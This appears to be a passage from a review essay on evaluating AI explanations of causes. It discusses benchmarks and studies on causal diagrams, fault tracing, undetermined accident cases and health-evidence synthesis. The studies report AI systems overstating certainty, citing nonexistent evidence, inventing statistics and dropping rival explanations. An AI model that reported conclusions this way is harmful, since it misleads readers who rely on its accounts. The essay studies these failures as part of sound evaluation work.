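- The most dramatic event (9 questions): models explained the resignation of Lebanon's prime minister by the deaths in the Beirut explosion but not by the destruction of medical facilities.

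Some of these may be faults in the answer key. One question asks why Taliban fighters spread across the streets of Kabul. In the key, the cause is that American troops had begun withdrawing in early July, while 12 of the 14 models answered that the Afghan president had fled. Direct causes are supposed to take priority over background conditions in this competition, so the models' answer looks at least as good.

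The instructions could also have produced the pattern. They included the question "Would this factor alone reasonably be enough to cause the event?" and told models to choose several options only if each was sufficient by itself. A spark isn't enough to start a fire without oxygen, so a model that followed this instruction strictly would reject many contributing causes. All 14 models received these instructions, so they could show the same pattern even without the shared training bias that Karafyllis and colleagues think explains it.

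By contrast, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *uir-cis at SemEval-2026 Task 12* that models selected too many options, because they accepted ones that fit their prior knowledge rather than the retrieved evidence. Which error is more common probably depends on the model and its instructions. An evaluator should therefore count missing causes and wrong causes separately, since a cautious system that misses causes can get the same overall score as a thorough one.

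### Rebuilding a causal diagram from a paper

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) presents ReCITE, a benchmark built from 292 academic papers that each contain a diagram of causes and effects, with arrows for the causal links. The researchers removed the diagram and direct references to it, then asked models to rebuild it from the text without a list of causes. An average diagram has 25 events or conditions and 37 links. The researchers told the models how many events or conditions to include, because the same text could justify a coarse diagram or a detailed one.

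An AI judge, DeepSeek v3.2, scored the results for precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's links that are valid. The judge compares each link with both the authors' diagram and the paper's text, and keeps the better score. A link the text supports can earn full credit even if it is missing from the diagram.

Recall measures how much of the authors' diagram the model recovered. The judge rates each of the authors' links as core, intermediate or peripheral, and gives the more important ones more weight:

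link recall = sum of (importance × how well the model captured the link) ÷ sum of importance

Suppose a diagram has one core link with a weight of 3 and two peripheral links with a weight of 1 each. A model that finds only the core link has a weighted recall of 3/5, even though it found only one of the three links.

The researchers also calculated stricter versions, which compare links only with the diagram and weight them equally:

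| Model | Precision | Recall | Strict precision | Strict recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.305 | 0.350 | 0.283 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.804 | 0.309 | 0.258 | 0.290 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.865 | 0.281 | 0.317 | 0.266 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.773 | 0.231 | 0.277 | 0.217 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.615 | 0.111 | 0.188 | 0.105 |

Most of the links that Claude Opus 4.5 drew had some support in the paper, but only about a third of them were in the authors' diagram. It also missed about 70% of the links in that diagram. An explanation can be largely faithful and still leave out most of the causes that the source's authors chose to show. Models reversed the direction of cause and effect in fewer than 1.1% of the links where they found the right pair of events.

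The precision scores may be too high, because an AI model judged which links a text supports, and such judges can fill in steps that the text leaves out. A second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, ranked the results in much the same order, but its scores differed from DeepSeek's by about 0.12 on average.

### Why models miss so many links

Saklad and colleagues tested whether the models had understood the causal links but chosen different events for their diagrams. They gave the models the authors' full list of events and asked only for the links. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.535 to 0.551. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is causal reasoning, not identifying the events.

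That comparison is misleading because the original score covers events as well as links and counts anything the text supports, while the second covers only links that appear in the diagram. The strict link score is more comparable to the second, and by that measure Claude's score rose from 0.297 to 0.551. These two figures still aren't fully comparable, since an AI judge produced the first and exact matching of names produced the second. Even so, choosing the right events seems to be a large part of the problem. Connecting them also seems to be a large part, since Claude still missed nearly half of the links when it had the complete list of events.

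The papers' wording also affects scores. The researchers had DeepSeek R1 label each event in the diagrams as explicit in the text, implied by it or absent. Every model scored about half as high on the papers that mentioned the fewest events as on those that mentioned the most. The length of the papers affected scores much less.

About 12% of the events did not appear in the text, even by implication. If these were spread evenly across the links, both events in a link would appear in the text for only about 77% of links (0.877 × 0.877). A model that kept strictly to the text would then correctly omit nearly a quarter of the links. That can't account for a recall as low as 0.305, but it means perfect recall isn't the right target for a faithful system.

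Some of the missed links were fairly obvious. One paper on farming in China's Qinba Mountains calls land and climate "the fundamental conditions for agricultural production" and measures them by sunshine, rainfall and arable land. The authors' diagram links all three to grain output. DeepSeek R1 mentioned rainfall in its reasoning but left rainfall and sunshine out of its diagram. It linked arable land to cash crops instead of grain, and added a link from flexible loans to cash crops.

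Each ReCITE case is one long document, so unlike a deep research task, it doesn't test whether a model can combine sources or deal with conflicts between them. The newest models it tested date from December 2025, and current ones may recover more.

### Tracing faults in cloud software

Engineers face a similar problem when a cloud service fails. Its many components depend on each other, so a fault in one can set off alerts in several others. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, January 2026) studied how models trace such alerts back to their cause. The study used 300 faults from two systems, one with 24 components and the other with 60. Six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, each had to propose three ranked explanations, naming the faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which it spread.

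Qwen 3 32B did best. One of its three explanations named the right component and fault type in up to 36% of cases on the smaller system and 9% on the larger one. Guessing would succeed in 6% of cases on the smaller system and 0.4% on the larger one.

A causal path that fit the system's structure was a poor sign of a correct diagnosis. When Llama 3.3 investigated the larger system step by step, at least one of its three paths followed real connections between components 73% of the time, but the model named the right component and fault type in only 1.7% of cases.

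Riddell and colleagues also examined the reasoning that led to the answers. From 170 examples, they developed a list of 16 failures:

| Group | Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert or log entry that doesn't exist |
| General | Wrong order in time | Infers a cause that came after its effect |
| General | Spurious cause | Claims a link that neither the alerts nor the system map supports |
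| General | Insufficient evidence | Bases a diagnosis on weak or vague evidence |
| General | Anchoring | Settles on one explanation early and neglects the others |
| General | Invalid inference | Commits a logical fallacy |
| General | Contradiction | Makes claims that can't all be true |
| Diagnosis | Misread measurement | Mistakes a rise for a fall, for example |
| Diagnosis | Confused source | Blames the component that reported the symptom |
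| Diagnosis | Unjustified precision | Blames one copy of a service with no evidence against that copy |
| Diagnosis | Arbitrary selection | Picks evidence without a consistent method |
| Procedure | Failure to update | Keeps a claim after later evidence contradicts it |
| Procedure | Imagined results | Treats an assumed tool result as a real one |
| Procedure | Excessive speculation | Speculates at length or in circles |
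| Procedure | Stalling | Repeats steps without making progress |
| Procedure | Arithmetic error | Miscalculates a figure |

GPT-5 then checked 3,073 runs for these failures. It found an average of 4.6 per run when the model answered in one pass, 4.8 when it planned its investigation first and 5.1 when it investigated step by step. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the runs, with an agreement score of 0.92.

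Anchoring, stalling, arbitrary selection and failure to update were most strongly associated with wrong answers. Runs with any one of these were at least 45% less likely to be correct than runs without it. These failures concern how the model searched for a cause and treated contrary evidence, so they may not show in the final explanation. An evaluator should also read the system's working notes if they are available.

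Insufficient evidence, however, was slightly more common in runs that contained a correct answer. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to give three explanations, since models often followed a good first explanation with a weak second or third. Asking for a fixed number of causes can therefore lead models to include unsupported ones. The competition's scoring can also discourage models from giving causes that the evidence supports.

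Removing the records of calls between components usually improved the models' diagnoses, apparently because the models had focused on those records and overlooked rarer signals. The study tested only fairly small open models, and every incident had a single known cause. In real investigations the cause is often less clear, and a model may then overstate what it has found.

### From choosing causes to writing an explanation

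A question with four options has 15 possible answers if one or more options can be correct. A diagram with 25 events has 25 × 24, or 600, possible links. A model that writes an explanation also has to decide which events to mention, how strongly to state each link and whose opinion it is reporting. It can also omit rival explanations, which a multiple-choice question would list.

The competition and ReCITE used different documents, models and scoring, so the gap between their scores of 0.95 and 0.305 doesn't measure how much harder it is to write an answer than to choose one. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tests one model on several versions of the task, using the same shipping accidents. The model chose the right broad category of cause 77% of the time. When it had to pick from 24 narrower causes, of which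 several could apply, it scored 0.49 out of 1. An AI judge gave its written explanations an average of 3.7 out of 5.

The model in that study had a description of each accident and reports on similar past accidents. Removing the past reports hardly changed its choice of broad category, but lowered the score for its written explanations to 3.3. In one case, it blamed an explosion on alcohol vapor because the crew had been drinking, but correctly identified propane gas when it had the past reports. A test that asked only for the broad category would have shown almost no benefit from the past reports.

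Models can also find a cause but lose the details needed to report the claim faithfully. *Reframing Responsibility* (2026) tested whether models could recover causal claims from English, Chinese and Arabic texts, along with who was held responsible, what kind of source made the claim and how certain it was. Models given only instructions struggled to recover complete claims, while models trained for the task did substantially better.

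Given a multiple-choice question about why the ferry closed, with "lost income" among the options, the AI system in the ferry case would probably choose that answer and get full marks. The test would not show that the system also blames the contractor for the breakdowns, or that it presents the operator's claim as fact.

An evaluator can learn more by using both formats. The system first writes its explanation and then, in a new question, chooses from a list of causes taken from the documents. The explanation has to come first because the list would give the causes away. If the system selects a cause that it left out of its explanation, it could recognize that cause when shown it. If it rejects a cause that the documents support, the problem lies in how it reads or weighs the evidence.

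## Do models admit when the sources leave the cause open?

The regulator in the ferry case investigated the breakdowns but could not determine their cause. An AI system that reads this finding has to decide both which cause is most likely and whether the documents establish it.

When several causes fit the same documents, naming only one will sometimes be wrong, even if it is the most likely. Suppose the evidence makes the contractor 40% likely to be responsible, old boats 35% and bad weather 25%. The contractor is the best guess, but that guess will be wrong in six out of ten such cases. A system that reports it as fact has picked the most likely cause but overstated how certain it is.

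The tests in the previous section mostly scored the first decision. More recent studies also score the second.

### Investigations that end without a cause

Accident investigators face both decisions, and many of their reports conclude that the cause is undetermined. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, October 2026) uses such reports to test whether AI models stop when they should. Of its 731 cases, 412 come from official investigations of aircraft, rail, shipping and chemical accidents and of vehicle defects. The other 319 are server faults at an internet company. These have no official reports, so an AI model labeled them. When the same model investigated 39 of the faults it had labeled as solved, it solved only 5. The main results exclude the server faults and cover 64 test cases. Officials had settled the cause in 23 of these and left it undetermined in 41.

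To build a case, a language model split the official report into facts, analysis and conclusions. It turned the facts into separate items of evidence with neutral titles, and held back any sentence that hinted at the outcome. The investigation then runs as follows:

1. The AI investigator receives a short brief, a few opening items and a list of titles for the rest. The median case has 115 items.
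2. In each turn, it writes notes on its current hypotheses and can request up to 12 more items.
3. Within 15 turns, it has to close the case with a cause and citations, or leave it open and explain what is missing.

An AI judge, GPT-6 Sol, then compares the answer with the cited evidence and the official conclusion. It marks an answer as overstated if it presents as established something that the evidence only suggests. A statement such as "the cause was not established" doesn't count as a claim. Bi and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge:

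| Investigator | Settled cases closed (%) | Undetermined cases left open (%) | Right cause named (%) | Overstated, GPT-6 Sol as judge (%) | Overstated, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 81.2 | 18.7 | 54 | 97 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 58.5 | 84 | 91 | 55 |
| Nautil-SFT | 44.9 | 93.5 | 56 | 35 | 11 |
| Nautil-RLVR | 81.2 | 85.4 | 62 | 38 | 20 |
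| GPT-6 Sol | 78.3 | 85.4 | not scored | not scored | 5 |

The two Nautil models are versions of Qwen3.5-9B that the researchers trained for this task. GPT-6 Sol did not judge its own answers.

Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right cause in 84% of cases but overstated the evidence in 91%. Only 9% of its answers were both right about the cause and free of overstatement. It settled on a cause in 17 of the 41 cases where the sources left it undetermined. It must also have overstated something in at least 18 of the 24 cases it left open, because the total could not otherwise reach 91%.

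The overstatement rate depends heavily on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5 judging, Gemini's rate falls to 55%, and 42% of its answers are right without overstating. On a sample of 50 answers from other models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol agreed about overstatement only half the time. A third judge, Grok 4.7, mostly agreed with GPT-6 Sol. All three found that models trained on these cases overstated much less than untrained ones, so that comparison is more reliable than any single percentage.

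The evidence from Bi and colleagues supports the claim that a model can be good at finding causes without this kind of judgment, but not their broader conclusion that the judgment doesn't come with capability. GPT-6 Sol had no special training for the task either, and by Sonnet 5's count it overstated in only 5% of its answers. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-6 Sol, because the reference material included one of its earlier answers. Still, the gap between 5% and 55% suggests that leading models differ a lot in this respect.

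### The aircraft that would not climb

One test case involves a small aircraft that twice failed to climb. On its third takeoff it reached about 20 feet and hit trees. A compression test after the accident found one weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons.

The untrained Qwen model took the compression reading as proof of a serious engine defect and treated the cause of the failure to climb as settled. Gemini wrote that the failure to climb was consistent with reduced engine power, and that the compression test supported this. It added that nobody could determine the precise reason for the low compression without maintenance records, but it also treated the cause of the failure to climb as settled. Nautil-SFT left the cause open, on the grounds that an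 unsupervised test does not establish that the engine failed during this flight.

Gemini's answer is closer to the official finding than its score suggests. A loss of power is a reasonable explanation for why the aircraft hit the trees, and officials gave it too, but the evidence doesn't establish why the engine lost power. The benchmark counts a case as settled only if officials found the cause they were looking for, which here was the reason for the power loss. The disagreement is therefore partly about which event needs explaining. But Gemini did go too far in asking what caused the low compression, because that assumes the unsupervised reading was correct.

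An answer can also overstate the evidence when the sources do establish the main cause. In a British rail accident, a departing train trapped a passenger's coat in its door, and closed-circuit television confirmed it. All three models named the trapped coat. The records also mentioned, with reservations, sunlight and poor contrast on the driver's monitor. Gemini presented these as the established reason the driver missed the passenger, while Nautil-SFT left open what the driver had seen. An evaluator who grades only the main cause would miss Gemini's overstatement.

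### Does the decision follow the evidence?

A model could do well on this test without weighing any evidence. Officials determined the cause in most cases from transport and chemical-safety boards, but in few from the American aviation and vehicle-defect agencies. A rule that labels the cause as settled in every case from the boards and open in every other case scores 83.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best model, Nautil-RLVR, scored 83.3.

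To rule out this shortcut, Bi and colleagues removed evidence from the 23 settled cases. In one version they removed the items that supported the conclusion, and in another the same number of unrelated items. A model that follows the evidence should stop closing the case only in the first version. Nautil-SFT closed 52% of the cases when unrelated items were missing and 26% when supporting items were missing. The corresponding rates were 100% and 93% for Gemini and 83% and 35% for GPT-6 Sol, though GPT-6 Sol's own earlier citations had defined which items counted as support.

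In one case about a fault in side air bags, the file contained 5,235 warranty claims, a record of the manufacturer's campaign to repair defective connectors, and crash tests with the air bags disabled. Without the repair record and the crash tests, Nautil-SFT treated the warranty claims as a sign of a possible component problem and left the case open, while the untrained model closed it based on those claims alone.

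With only 23 cases, the difference between Nautil-SFT and Gemini could be due to chance. The method is still useful to anyone testing a deep research system, because it needs only a set of documents and a decision about which of them the conclusion depends on.

### Training a model to leave a case open

GPT-6 Sol wrote the training material, an example investigation for each of 545 cases, with access to the official analysis and verdict. Each investigation included notes, requests for evidence, and a ledger that marked every hypothesis as open, favored or weakened. Nautil-SFT is Qwen3.5-9B trained to imitate these investigations.

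The training hardly improved the model's ability to find causes, which went from 54% to 56%, but it changed how the model reported them. The share of the model's causal claims that were supported by evidence it had read and cited rose from 26% to 78%. The share of answers that were right and not overstated rose from 3% to 43%.

When Bi and colleagues trained the model without examples of unsolved cases, it never left an undetermined case open and overstated in 84% of its answers. This suggests that a model trained only on questions with known answers may not learn that "undetermined" is an acceptable answer.

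Nautil-RLVR then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards or penalizes each attempt. It gained a point for a right decision about closing and lost one for a wrong decision, and it also lost credit for faults such as missing citations. The training nearly doubled the share of settled cases that it closed. But its decisions followed the evidence less closely, and it discussed the main rival explanation in 17% of its answers, down from 38%. A different reward, which also gave credit for the quality of the written conclusion, had a worse side effect. The model closed only 17% of the settled cases.

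### The same data, a different request

Training may not be the only problem, because a model can be careful about causes in one conversation and careless in the next. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, studied this in June with four leading models. An answer shows "causal caution" if it does three things:

- It acknowledges that the evidence is not enough to establish a cause.
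- It names a specific obstacle, such as reverse causation, the lack of a comparison group, or another factor that could explain both events.
- It proposes a further check, such as an experiment.

Okumura wrote six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI, none with enough evidence to establish a cause. In one, labor costs were 15% lower on average at firms that used AI, but those firms may also have differed in size and industry. For each scenario, an academic request asked the model to examine the data logically from the perspective of causal relationships. A practical request asked for advice on a management decision, in a form suitable for a meeting. Each model answered each request ten times, for 480 answers in all.

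An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 3. A vague reservation, such as advice to consider the matter carefully, scored 1. An answer had to name a specific alternative explanation to score 2, the minimum that counted as cautious. In a follow-up experiment, Okumura repeated the practical requests and then added one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

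| Model | Cautious, academic request (%) | Cautious, practical request (%) | Cautious after the added sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0 | 18.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT 5.5 | 100.0 | 16.7 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7 | 6.7 | 73.3 |

Almost all the cautious answers to practical requests came from one scenario, where the question was how the company should judge the matter. In that scenario, 34 of 40 answers were cautious, compared with only 1 of 200 in the other five, where the request was for a recommendation or for help explaining one.

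The models evidently could spot the weaknesses in the data, but it is less clear why they left them out. Okumura suggests that the pull toward being helpful suppresses caution. However, the academic request and the added sentence both mention causal relationships, and the practical request does not, so some of the difference may come from that hint rather than the business setting. A fairer comparison would give the hint in both settings or in neither. The experiment also used only Japanese prompts and one subject, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was one of the models under test. Okumura's own scores for 50 answers matched the judge's 90% of the time.

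Even so, few people who need an explanation for a meeting will ask whether the sources establish the cause, so the low figures may be closer to ordinary use. An evaluator can check whether the wording of the request matters by giving a system the same documents with two different requests. For the ferry, the evaluator could ask whether the documents establish why the breakdowns rose, and separately ask for a paragraph telling the board why they rose. The claim about the contractor should be equally strong in both answers.

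### Asking for accuracy can backfire

Since one sentence restored caution in Okumura's experiment, it might seem enough to ask for accuracy from the start. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that this can make matters worse. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three ways in which a summary can broaden a finding:

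- It turns a result about particular people into a statement about a whole group.
- It moves a result from the past tense to the present.
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

In one case, the source reported that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease.

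When models were told not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds that a summary broadened the conclusion were 1.90 times as high as under a plain request (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). If half the summaries had broad conclusions under the plain request, this would mean about 66% did under the accuracy instruction. The effect varied by model. For 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had broad conclusions themselves, the number of summaries with broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

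Nobody has established why the instruction backfired, and Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one wording of it. The newest models they tested date from early 2025. They also counted some changes that an evaluator might accept, such as a switch from "was associated" to "is associated". They tested how widely models apply a finding, which provides little evidence about whether models invent causes. But a causal explanation can go wrong in the same way, when a system presents a cause that operated in one trial or one town as a general rule.

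Human experts did better on the same material. Professional summaries of 100 medical articles, published in *NEJM Journal Watch*, were not broader than the articles by a statistically significant margin. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the professional ones.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, direct test of causal wording. Three models wrote headlines for 1,000 abstracts about meaningless correlations, such as one between air quality in a Hawaiian town and interest in avocado toast. When the models wrote as journalists, 35% of GPT-4o-Mini's headlines claimed or suggested a cause, compared with 29% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 17.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. An earlier study found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people.

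Some of the abstracts included a warning that correlation does not imply causation, but the warning made little difference. Claude's headlines claimed only a correlation 85.7% of the time when the abstract included the warning, and 84.1% of the time when it had neither the warning nor any causal wording. These rates are mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and headlines are prone to exaggeration. The experiment does show that a caveat in a source doesn't necessarily reach the reader.

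Sources can also overstate their own findings. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a trained classifier to check for causal claims in the conclusions of 81,132 studies in which researchers observed people without running an experiment. It found that 31% of the studies made one. A summary that repeats such a claim is still faithful to its source, so an evaluator should record any doubts about the source separately.

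### Overconfident conclusions about health

Deep research systems have to judge the strength of evidence across many sources. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews, in which experts pool the studies on a medical question and rate how certain the result is. An AI system gets the question, searches the web and writes a paragraph. A filter hides the Cochrane review so the system can't copy its conclusion. An AI judge then compares the individual facts in the paragraph with the review.

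The best system in the original test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 on a scale where 1 is perfect. By September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 0.411 on a newer set of reviews. The experts' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers, so the low scores aren't mainly caused by the scoring method.

To see what went wrong, Jung and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen logs of systems at work. In 18 of them, the system failed at synthesis, the step in which it combines what it has found into a conclusion. Two kinds of failure stood out:

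- Overstated certainty: the system turned "insufficient" or "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works. This happened even when the system had retrieved the Cochrane review.
- Invented statistics: the system reported a precise effect or reduction in risk that appeared in none of its sources.

Problems with finding or choosing sources appeared in only 6 of the 20 logs. Some systems read older studies when newer and better ones were available, and others used studies of the wrong patients or treatments.

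The systems were instructed to flag evidence that was limited, low in quality or inconsistent, and never to make anything up. Like the accuracy request in the summary study, these instructions did not prevent the errors. In a separate sample, an answer from Gemini 3 Pro cited "high-quality evidence" that a diet for lowering blood pressure prevents heart disease. The Cochrane review rated the certainty of that evidence as low to very low.

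A mismatch with the Cochrane review doesn't always mean that an answer is unfaithful to its sources. Asked about surgery for bleeding in the brain, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials and pooled analyses had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery, but the review concluded that surgery may help. The system might have correctly reported the studies it read and missed other evidence. But an invented statistic is unfaithful whatever the review concluded, and an evaluator can detect it by searching the retrieved pages for the number.

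### When the documents do settle the cause

A system can avoid all of these errors by never committing to a cause, but that is also unfaithful if the documents establish one. Suppose the regulator had found that the contractor fitted the wrong fuel filters to every boat that broke down. An answer that the cause "remains unclear" would misrepresent the regulator's finding.

Nautil-SFT made this mistake often, stating a definite cause in fewer than half of the settled cases. In one of them, an aircraft engine ran smoothly until the pilot switched to the left fuel tank, then lost power. Investigators found that somebody had added an unguarded valve to the fuel line. The valve was on, and fuel from the left tank could reach the engine only when the valve was off. Nautil-SFT misread the valve test and left the cause open. Nautil-RLVR read the test correctly but called the valve's role plausible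 and unproven. Gemini, which often overstated elsewhere, correctly concluded that the valve caused the power loss.

Jung and colleagues also found this error in health conclusions. Some systems described the certainty of findings as low or very low when the Cochrane review rated it moderate or high, which could lead a reader to dismiss a treatment that works.

Sources can also settle a cause by elimination. If a complete record of the contractor's work shows that it never touched the boats that broke down, then work it did on them can't be the cause. If the record is incomplete, the question stays open. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested three models on negative answers of this kind, though not on causes. When allowed to abstain, the models drew fewer negative answers from incomplete sources, but they also stayed uncertain more often when the source was complete. In *ClosureBench* (2026),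 a DeepSeek model failed to rule something out in about 14% of the cases where a complete source ruled it out.

The two errors don't always trade off so directly. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from half the questions in two medical exam datasets and told five models they could decline to answer. The models still chose an option on about 70% of the altered questions. A prompt that encouraged them to abstain when uncertain cut this to 48%. The same prompt lowered four models' accuracy on the unaltered questions by an average of only one percentage point. The fifth model, Grok 3, improved the most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the unaltered ones.

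### Scoring both errors

A test that contains only settled cases rewards systems for always naming a cause, and one that contains only undetermined cases rewards them for never naming one. Mixing the two isn't enough if the evaluator uses ordinary accuracy. In the 64 investigations, a system that left every case open would be right 64% of the time. Bi and colleagues used balanced accuracy instead:

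balanced accuracy = (share of settled cases closed + share of undetermined cases left open) ÷ 2

A system scores 50% if it always treats the cause as settled or always leaves it open. Gemini scored 79% and Nautil-SFT 69%, but they had opposite weaknesses, so the evaluator should report accuracy on settled and open cases separately, as well as the average.

Balanced accuracy treats the two errors as equally serious, which they may not be. An evaluator can set a cost for each. Suppose a system thinks the documents establish the cause with probability p. Let O be the cost of overstating and H the cost of hedging when the cause is settled. The average cost of each choice is then:

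stating the cause = (1 − p) × O

hedging = p × H

Overstating the cause carries a penalty O, and hedging when the sources establish the cause carries a penalty H. If p is the probability that the sources establish the cause, stating it has the lower expected penalty when p is greater than O ÷ (O + H). If O is three times H, the system should state the cause only when p exceeds 75%. If hedging carries no penalty, the system never scores better by stating the cause, so a test meant to discourage overstatement can end up rewarding empty answers.

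The documents often support something between "established" and "unknown", so the test needs cases of that kind too. An evaluator could write three versions of the regulator's finding in the ferry case and leave the other documents alone:

| The regulator's finding | Faithful answer | Overstated | Over-hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could not determine the cause | The cause is undetermined | The contractor caused the breakdowns | None |
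| The contractor's work may have contributed | The regulator says the contractor's work may have contributed | The contractor caused the breakdowns | Nothing points to a cause |
| The contractor fitted the wrong filters, which caused the breakdowns | The regulator found that the contractor's filters caused the breakdowns | The contractor caused the closure | The cause remains unclear |

A hedge should get credit only if it is specific, because "more research is needed" could be said of any set of documents. A useful answer about the breakdowns would name the doubtful link and the evidence that could settle it, such as an inspection of the failed parts. Bi and colleagues also scored this, and the more cautious model, Nautil-SFT, did worse. It named specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open, while Gemini did so in all of its open cases.

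## How can omitted rival explanations be detected?

Most of the checks described so far start from a sentence in the answer, so they can't catch a rival explanation that the answer leaves out. To catch one, the evaluator has to work from the documents to the answer.

Some omissions are acceptable. Models left out most of the causal links in ReCITE's papers, but many of those links were compatible with the ones the models reported. Leaving out a rival explanation is more serious, because if the rival is right, the answer may have named the wrong cause.

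### Where the rival went missing

Suppose an answer about the ferry leaves out the union's claim that staff cuts cost the service its passengers. This could have happened in three ways:

- Never retrieved: the system didn't open any document that contains the rival.
- Retrieved but omitted: the system opened such a document, but the rival appears in neither its notes nor its answer.
- Dropped without a reason: the system's notes discuss the rival, but the answer leaves it out or rejects it without giving grounds.

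If the system never retrieved a rival explanation, that suggests a weak search. In the other two cases, the system retrieved the rival but omitted it, which suggests suppression, although inattention is also possible. The answer may read the same in all three cases, so an evaluator needs the system's working notes and its retrieval log, which lists the documents it opened. The notes may be incomplete, since a model can consider a rival without writing it down.

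A report can cite every source correctly even if the search behind it was one-sided. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how a system can read a document that supports one side, write similar queries, open more documents like it, and stop before it finds any counterevidence. To measure this, they fixed a set of documents for each question and scored each document from −1 to 1 according to which side it supported. Two open models then searched for evidence on 200 questions from systematic reviews. Even with the same set of documents, the average score of those the models read differed by 0.24 depending on whether supporting or opposing studies came first.

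Xiao and colleagues reduced this difference to 0.15 with a statistical correction based on the probability that the system would open each document. An outside evaluator will rarely have those probabilities. A cruder test is to run the same question twice, with the search results in opposite orders, and see whether the cause given in the answer changes.

No correction can recover the contents of documents that the system had no way to reach, but an evaluator can calculate how much they might matter. If r is the average score of the reachable documents and u is the share that are unreachable, the average for the whole set lies between:

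(1 − u) × r − u and (1 − u) × r + u

If r is 0.6 and a quarter of the documents are unreachable, the true average could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.70. The reachable documents look strongly one-sided, but the full set might be close to evenly split.

*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for deep research systems, separates failures of search from omissions by scoring each case twice. In a test of seven models on 24 cases, its authors measured how much of the required knowledge appeared in the retrieved material, and then how much appeared in the final report. An evaluator can do the same for rival explanations:

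rival retention = rivals in the answer ÷ rivals in the documents the system opened

An AI system can retrieve the right evidence and still not use it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), AI agents could run experiments before diagnosing a problem. In 91% of sessions, they saw a result that distinguished between possible causes before they committed to one, but their diagnostic accuracy in those sessions was only 0.30. The evidence was rarely hard to isolate, since in 97% of those sessions a single intervention produced such a result.

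### Narrative collapse

A system that has read everything can still lack good grounds for naming one cause. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, calls an answer a "narrative collapse" if it presents one explanation as settled when the evidence fits several. A list of factors can also be a narrative collapse if it doesn't show that some of them are incompatible.

One of McCormick's examples is the old theory that "bad air" caused epidemics. Foul smells, damp and sewage did predict disease, and the sanitary reforms the theory inspired often improved health. But these observations also fitted the theory that germs caused disease, because dirty surroundings exposed people to germs. Researchers could decide between the theories by comparing people who drank from different water sources or by growing microbes in a laboratory, but not by recording more smells and deaths.

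McCormick proves that no rule for choosing a single answer can be reliable when two mechanisms would produce exactly the same data but give different answers. Suppose mechanisms M₁ and M₂ give the answers a₁ and a₂. The rule depends only on the data, so it gives a₁ with the same probability p₁, and a₂ with the same probability p₂, whichever mechanism is real. It can give only one answer at a time, so p₁ + p₂ is at most 1.

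The rule's chance of error is 1 − p₁ if M₁ is real and 1 − p₂ if M₂ is real. The average of the two is:

((1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂)) ÷ 2 = 1 − (p₁ + p₂) ÷ 2, which is at least 1/2

The larger of the two error rates can't be smaller than their average, so the rule is wrong at least half the time under at least one of the mechanisms. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because both mechanisms would produce that data too. By the same reasoning, if three mechanisms give three different answers, the worst-case error rate is at least two-thirds.

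This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't mean that half of all single-cause explanations are wrong. If M₁ is real 90% of the time, a system that always answers a₁ will be wrong only 10% of the time, though it will be wrong every time M₂ is real. The bound doesn't apply to a system that reports both possibilities.

McCormick's paper is about scientific inference from observational data, so applying its argument to documents is an extension. Unlike raw data, a document can state the cause, and the reader may have good reason to trust it. The argument applies best when the documents report only events, as document 1 does. McCormick doesn't measure how often current systems produce narrative collapse, and calls this an open empirical question.

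The paper proposes five criteria for scoring answers. Applied to the ferry's breakdowns, they would be:

- Coverage of compatible answers: the answer includes every cause that fits the documents, such as the contractor's work, bad weather or reduced spending on maintenance.
- Separation of incompatible answers: it makes clear which explanations conflict, instead of blaming "a combination of factors".
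- Stated assumptions: it says what a reader would have to assume in order to blame the contractor, for example that nothing else about the boats changed that winter.
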